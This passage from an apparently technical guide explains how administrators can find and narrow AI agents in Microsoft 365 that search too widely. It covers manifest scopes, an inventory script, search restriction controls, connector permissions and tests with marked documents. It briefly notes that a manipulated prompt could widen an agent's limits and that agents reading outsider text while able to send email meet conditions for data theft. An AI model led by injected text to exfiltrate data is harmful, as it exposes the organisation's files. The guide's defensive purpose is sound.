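*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) covers two more systems: AgenTRIM, which filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives limits from the wording of the task. The survey warns that a manipulated prompt could cause PAuth to set a wider limit than the user intended. It finds that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks. A required scope in a manifest would need the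 same measurements, particularly of how often the agent couldn't answer questions it should have answered.

### Objections to a required scope

A written `all` is easier to find than a missing line, even if many builders write it by habit, and a company could require a reason for it or a second person's approval. Some builders would choose `all` because of limits such as Copilot's maximum of five Teams chats. Microsoft would need to raise that limit before requiring a list.

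Narrow lists also go out of date. Listing a library prevents most of this because new policies are included automatically, but the list still breaks if the policies move to a new site. The agent should then tell the employee that it found nothing and name the agent's owner, so that somebody repairs the list. This upkeep still takes work, and a company with hundreds of agents and no owners for them might reasonably decide that it can't keep narrow lists up to date.

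Some assistants are meant to search everything. Someone trying to find out which team has dealt with a supplier before can't name the right site in advance. An assistant for that job should have `all` in its manifest, which is the only word the rule requires its builder to add.

### Moving old manifests to the new rule

Microsoft could avoid breaking existing agents by making the change in stages:

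1. Document what every missing list means today, including those for email and Dataverse.
2. Show a warning when a manifest in an existing version has no scope, without changing what the agent can search.
3. Require `scope` in a new version, and provide a converter that copies existing lists and writes `all` where there was none.
4. Give each converted `all` an end date, by which the agent's owner has to narrow it or confirm it with a reason.
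5. Retire the old versions on a date announced well in advance.

The converter is meant to make wide scopes visible. It doesn't make anyone safer by itself, because each agent can still search exactly what it could before. Access shrinks only if owners narrow the scopes in response to the end date, and they could confirm every `all` without thinking about it.

Microsoft has let security policies break existing agents before. In Copilot Studio, every connector is available to every builder by default, but administrators can block some with data policies. According to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*, enforcement has been mandatory for all tenants since early 2025, and existing agents that violate a new policy fail when somebody publishes or runs them.

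Faulty filters in the Retrieval API need different treatment, because a converter can't guess what the developer meant. Microsoft could first add a field to each response showing whether the filter took effect, then return an error for faulty filters in the next version of the API. Some developers would learn from the new field that their filters had never worked.

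## How can administrators find and narrow agents that already read too much?

Administrators can act without waiting for Microsoft to change the manifest format. They can list their organisation's agents, find those that have a capability but no list of sources, and start with the ones that could do the most harm. Microsoft 365 has the best-documented controls for this, but the quickest way to find unscoped agents requires an extra licence, and administrators can't edit an agent's sources from the admin center.

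### Listing the agents

Administrators can start with the Agent Registry, under Agents > All agents in the Microsoft 365 admin center. According to Microsoft, it lists every agent integrated with Copilot, including those that employees have built and shared. Administrators can export the list.

According to Wombatech's *Understand agent details in Microsoft 365 admin center*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, the "Data & tools" tab in each agent's details shows what kinds of content the agent can read, which sources it names and which tools it can use. For an HR policy agent with no list of sources, the tab would probably show "Organization files" but no SharePoint address. A blank tab could mean that the developer configured nothing, that the agent is of a type that doesn't report these details, or that the details haven't reached the admin center yet.

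Microsoft has a separate Power Platform inventory for agents made in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder. According to Microsoft, it includes drafts and usually reflects changes within 20 minutes. It shows how many people and groups each agent is open to, whether users have to sign in, and which tools run on the maker's credentials. For knowledge sources, it shows connectors and whether web search is on, but not SharePoint sites, so an agent limited to one library looks the same as an agent that searches everything.

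Some agents are hard to check from either list. Custom engine agents run on their developers' own code and have no standard description of their sources, so Practical 365 advises checking the tool used to build them. Agents made in SharePoint are stored as files in its document libraries. PnP's *Get list of SharePoint Agents with PowerShell*, a community script, exports their capabilities and the addresses they refer to, but the person running it needs access to all the locations involved.

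### A check for missing lists

Reading the tabs one by one is slow. The tenant tested in the Microsoft 365 blog post *The sad state of governance APIs for Copilot and Agent 365* (michev.info) had 251 agents in July 2026. At two minutes per agent, reading their tabs would take more than eight hours.

A script can do most of this work. Microsoft's *Get Copilot package details* describes a request that returns one agent's details, including a field called `definition`. Microsoft says this field holds the complete definition or manifest as JSON text. The organisation needs a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. This pseudocode reports each capability that lacks its scoping array:

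```
scoping_fields = {
    OneDriveAndSharePoint: [items_by_url, items_by_sharepoint_ids],
    GraphConnectors:       [connections],
    TeamsMessages:         [urls],
    Meetings:              [items_by_id],
    Email:                 [folders, shared_mailbox],
    Dataverse:             [knowledge_sources],
    WebSearch:             [sites]
}

for each agent in the tenant's list of packages:
    details = get package details for agent.id
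    for each declarative agent definition in details.elementDetails:
        manifest = parse definition as JSON
        if manifest has no capabilities:
            report agent, "check by hand"
        for each capability in manifest.capabilities:
            fields = scoping_fields[capability.name]
            if fields exist and all are missing or empty:
                report agent, capability.name
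```

The script would report `OneDriveAndSharePoint` for the HR policy agent's first manifest and nothing for the version that lists the HR site. It would also report an email capability that names only group mailboxes, but not one that names a shared mailbox, which replaces the user's own.

An administrator should first try the script on an agent whose manifest they know, because the field may contain less than Microsoft's description suggests. In Microsoft's sample response, the definition has only an ID, a version and a name. In an early test of the preview, michev.info's *First iteration of Agent 365 APIs now available on the Graph* found that this part of the response usually held the agent's suggested prompts. The script therefore flags a manifest with no capabilities instead of passing it, even though some agents really have none.

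The script also misses scopes that exist but are too wide. It would pass an agent that lists `contoso.sharepoint.com/sites`, or one that names the Jira connection but no project, so someone still has to read the lists it finds.

### Which agents to narrow first

Administrators should start with agents that don't check the user's permissions, such as those whose tools run on their maker's credentials. Microsoft (2026) lists agents without authentication and agents shared too broadly among ten common misconfigurations, and provides queries that security staff can use to find them.

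For the remaining agents, an administrator can consider how many people use the agent, how sensitive its sources are, and whether it both reads text written by outsiders and can send data out. An agent that searches all of SharePoint probably reads some outside text, such as suppliers' documents. The tools listed for each agent show whether it can send email or update an outside system.

Two unscoped SharePoint agents have the same scope, so the sensitivity of what they can retrieve depends on who uses them. Here is one possible order for three invented agents, none of which has a list of SharePoint sources:

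| Agent | Users | Sensitive files its users can open | Can it send data out? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent | 40 buyers | Contracts and prices | Yes, by email | 1 |
| Results agent | 12 finance staff | Payroll and unpublished results | No | 2 |
| HR policy agent | All 500 staff | Few, for most of them | No | 3 |

The supplier agent comes first because it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. A company more worried about accidents than attacks could reasonably start with the HR agent, since a stray file has many more chances to appear when 500 people are asking questions.

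Finding out how many people use an agent may also require a licence. The Agent Map, a visual version of the registry, can show the 100 agents with the most users, but Microsoft limits that filter to smaller tenants. It gives the limit as 4,000 agents in one place and 4,000 users in another. The sharing counts in the Power Platform inventory are a rough substitute, though they include people who could use an agent but don't.

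Administrators can find the sensitive sites with the data risk assessments in Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for protecting data. According to Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, an assessment runs every week on the organisation's 100 most active SharePoint sites. For each site, it reports how many files are sensitive, whether they are labelled, how widely people have shared them and how many people use them.

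A sensitive site with few users, such as one that five people use for redundancy plans, would probably never be among the 100 busiest, so an administrator should add it to a custom assessment. The permissions report in SharePoint Advanced Management, a set of controls that comes with Copilot, supports far more sites, about a million. Both tools detect oversharing but not unscoped agents.

### Editing the agent or limiting its users

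The best remedy is usually to give the agent a specific list of sources, but only its developer can do that, in the tool used to build it. If the developer has left, an administrator can assign a new owner. Microsoft supports reassigning shared agents only if they were built in Agent Builder or Copilot Studio.

In Agent Builder, the owner can also narrow many connectors, for example to one Jira project, Confluence space or Google Drive folder. Microsoft says that if the right project doesn't appear, the administrator may not have set up this kind of scoping, or the owner may lack access to the project.

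When an update to a published agent needs an administrator's approval, the previous version stays available until somebody approves the update. The agent can therefore go on searching everything for weeks after its developer has narrowed its scope.

While the owner works on the list, an administrator can limit the agent to certain people. The admin center has separate settings for who may install an agent and who already has it installed, and both need checking. If someone has installed the agent for the whole organisation, everyone gets it, even if only the HR team may install it. Limiting the audience doesn't change the scope, so the agent can still reach as much content as before for each remaining user.

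Blocking the agent is quicker and removes it from everyone who has installed it. However, according to Practical 365, the admin center's controls work only in Microsoft 365, so if the developer has also put the agent on a custom website, it will keep running there.

### Hiding a site from search

An administrator can also limit what Copilot's search returns without changing the agents. Microsoft has two similarly named controls for this and is retiring one of them.

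Restricted SharePoint Search limits organisation-wide search and Copilot to a list of up to 100 sites. According to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, people can still find their own OneDrive files, email and chats. They can also find files from sites they visit often, files shared with them directly, and files they have viewed, edited or created, up to a combined limit of 2,000 recent items. A hub site counts as one entry but brings in all its associated sites, so adding one can admit many sites that nobody has reviewed.

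The setting takes effect within an hour, but it narrows search for everyone, including people who don't use Copilot. It also stops Agent Builder from using SharePoint as a knowledge source. A builder therefore couldn't limit an agent to the policy library, and might instead upload copies of the policies, which don't keep the originals' permissions.

Organisations have not been able to turn on Restricted SharePoint Search since 31 July 2026, and it will stop working after 31 January 2027, according to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026). Microsoft won't move existing settings to another control, so hidden sites may become searchable again. Administrators can run `Get-SPOTenantRestrictedSearchMode` to check whether it is on, according to Topedia's *Restricted SharePoint Search will be retired in SharePoint Online*.

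Microsoft recommends Restricted Content Discovery as the replacement for Restricted SharePoint Search, but it leaves every site searchable unless somebody hides it. A company with 1,000 sites and 100 on its list of searchable sites would have to hide the other 900 to get the same result, then hide new sites as people created them. Microsoft advises against hiding so many sites because Copilot's answers become less accurate and complete. The move may also require extra licences, according to *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* (Berry, 2026).

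Restricted Content Discovery leaves permissions alone, so people can still open a hidden site's files directly. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* gives several other limits:

- People can still search from within the site.
- Copilot can still summarise a document that somebody has open in Word.
- Administrators can't apply the setting to OneDrive.
- On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change may take over a week to reach search and Copilot.

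Originally, users could also find files from a hidden site if they owned them or had used them recently. Microsoft (2026) announced that recently viewed, edited or shared files would stop appearing, and expected to finish the change in late September. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), the effect is unlikely to be dramatic because the change removes a "corner case". Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention files that someone owns but hasn't used recently, so those may still appear.

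It is also unclear what happens if an agent's manifest names a hidden site. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) describes the control as excluding sites from both Copilot and agents. But searches within a site are exempt, and Microsoft doesn't say whether this exemption covers queries from an agent limited to one site. Administrators should test this before relying on the control.

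If people outside a chosen group shouldn't be able to open the site at all, Restricted Access Control is the stronger choice. It limits a site or a OneDrive account to that group, even where someone has overshared individual files. This shrinks P(u) itself, so anyone outside the group loses access in every tool, including Copilot. Purview policies can also stop Copilot and agents from using files with certain sensitivity labels, but they can't protect a sensitive file that nobody has labelled.

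### Switching off connectors

Federated connectors, which let Copilot read services such as Notion in real time, have a separate switch. For much of 2026, administrators could turn them all off with the PowerShell command `Set-FederatedConnectorToggle`. Topedia reports that the command also applied to connectors Microsoft had not yet added, and that administrators could then turn individual connectors back on for chosen groups.

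Microsoft scheduled the command's retirement for 25 August. Microsoft's *Manage Copilot connectors (Global setting) from Agent 365* says that from 5 October, a tenant setting called "Allowed agent types" was to control connectors as well as agents. If an administrator does nothing, the tenant follows whatever that setting already allows. The announcement doesn't say that an earlier decision to turn connectors off will carry over, so anyone who used the command should check the new setting and the list of connectors. They will probably have to do this by hand, because michev.info found in July that scripts could change only five of the dozens of Copilot and Agent 365 settings, and "Allowed agent types" wasn't one of them.

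For outside assistants, administrators can limit the permissions that Microsoft grants. Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector* gives the steps for Claude. In Entra, the administrator opens the application "M365 MCP Server for Claude", selects a permission such as Mail.Read and revokes it. To limit the connector to certain people, the administrator turns on "Assignment required" and adds the same users to both of Claude's applications, the server and the client.

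Revoked permissions can come back by accident. Anthropic sometimes adds a permission to the connector, and some Teams tools then fail until an administrator repeats the original consent. This restores all the connector's permissions, including any revoked on purpose, so the administrator has to revoke those again.

If an organisation allows Claude's "write tools", Claude can also send data out in email and Teams messages. Certain write tools are off by default for some organisations that added the connector before 9 November 2026. On or after 9 December, Anthropic will turn those tools on unless an administrator has explicitly blocked them, and users will have to approve each use.

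Claude still has no equivalent of OpenAI's allowlist of SharePoint sites. On Enterprise plans, however, an owner can now block files and email by sensitivity label, a feature in beta. The connector also blocks content whose label it can't determine.

### Testing with marked documents

After narrowing an agent, an administrator can run a fuller version of the builder's test with an unusual phrase. This version uses several harmless documents, some inside the intended scope and some outside it, each with its own phrase, such as "amber heron allowance". If the HR policy agent should search only the policy library, the results for two test accounts should be:

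| Location of the test document | Who may open it | HR manager | Ordinary employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy library | All staff | Finds it | Finds it |
| Policy library | HR manager only | Finds it | Doesn't find it |
| HR site, outside the library | All staff | Doesn't find it | Doesn't find it |
| Payroll site | HR manager only | Doesn't find it | Doesn't find it |

The restricted file in the library tests permission trimming, and the files outside the library test the scope. Testing only from an ordinary employee's account would miss a scope that wrongly includes the payroll site, because trimming would hide the payroll file from that employee anyway.

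The administrator should run the same test before narrowing the agent. With no list of sources, the HR manager's account should find all four documents. If it can't find the payroll document then, failing to find it afterwards is no evidence that the new scope works.

Several faults can make an agent look narrower than it is. New SharePoint files may take several minutes to reach an agent. Microsoft says that if a test account has no Copilot licence, SharePoint searches can fail with only a general message that the agent couldn't respond. Claude searches only for files that Microsoft's index marks as documents, and Anthropic says that Claude shows no error when it misses other files.

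Even with those faults ruled out, a clean result applies only to the accounts, documents and questions tested. The agent may have retrieved a marked passage and left it out of the answer, or other passages may have ranked above it. Testers are less likely to miss a marked passage if they ask for the exact phrase and then ask about the same subject in ordinary words. A clean result also can't show what the agent revealed before somebody narrowed its scope, or whether an attacker could misuse the documents that remain in scope.

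Administrators should repeat the test whenever the agent, its sources or people's permissions change, and whenever somebody adds a connector that an agent with no `connections` list could search. They should also repeat it when Microsoft makes changes that could affect what agents can search. For example, a company that still uses Restricted SharePoint Search should test its agents again in early February 2027, when sites that the setting had hidden may return to search.
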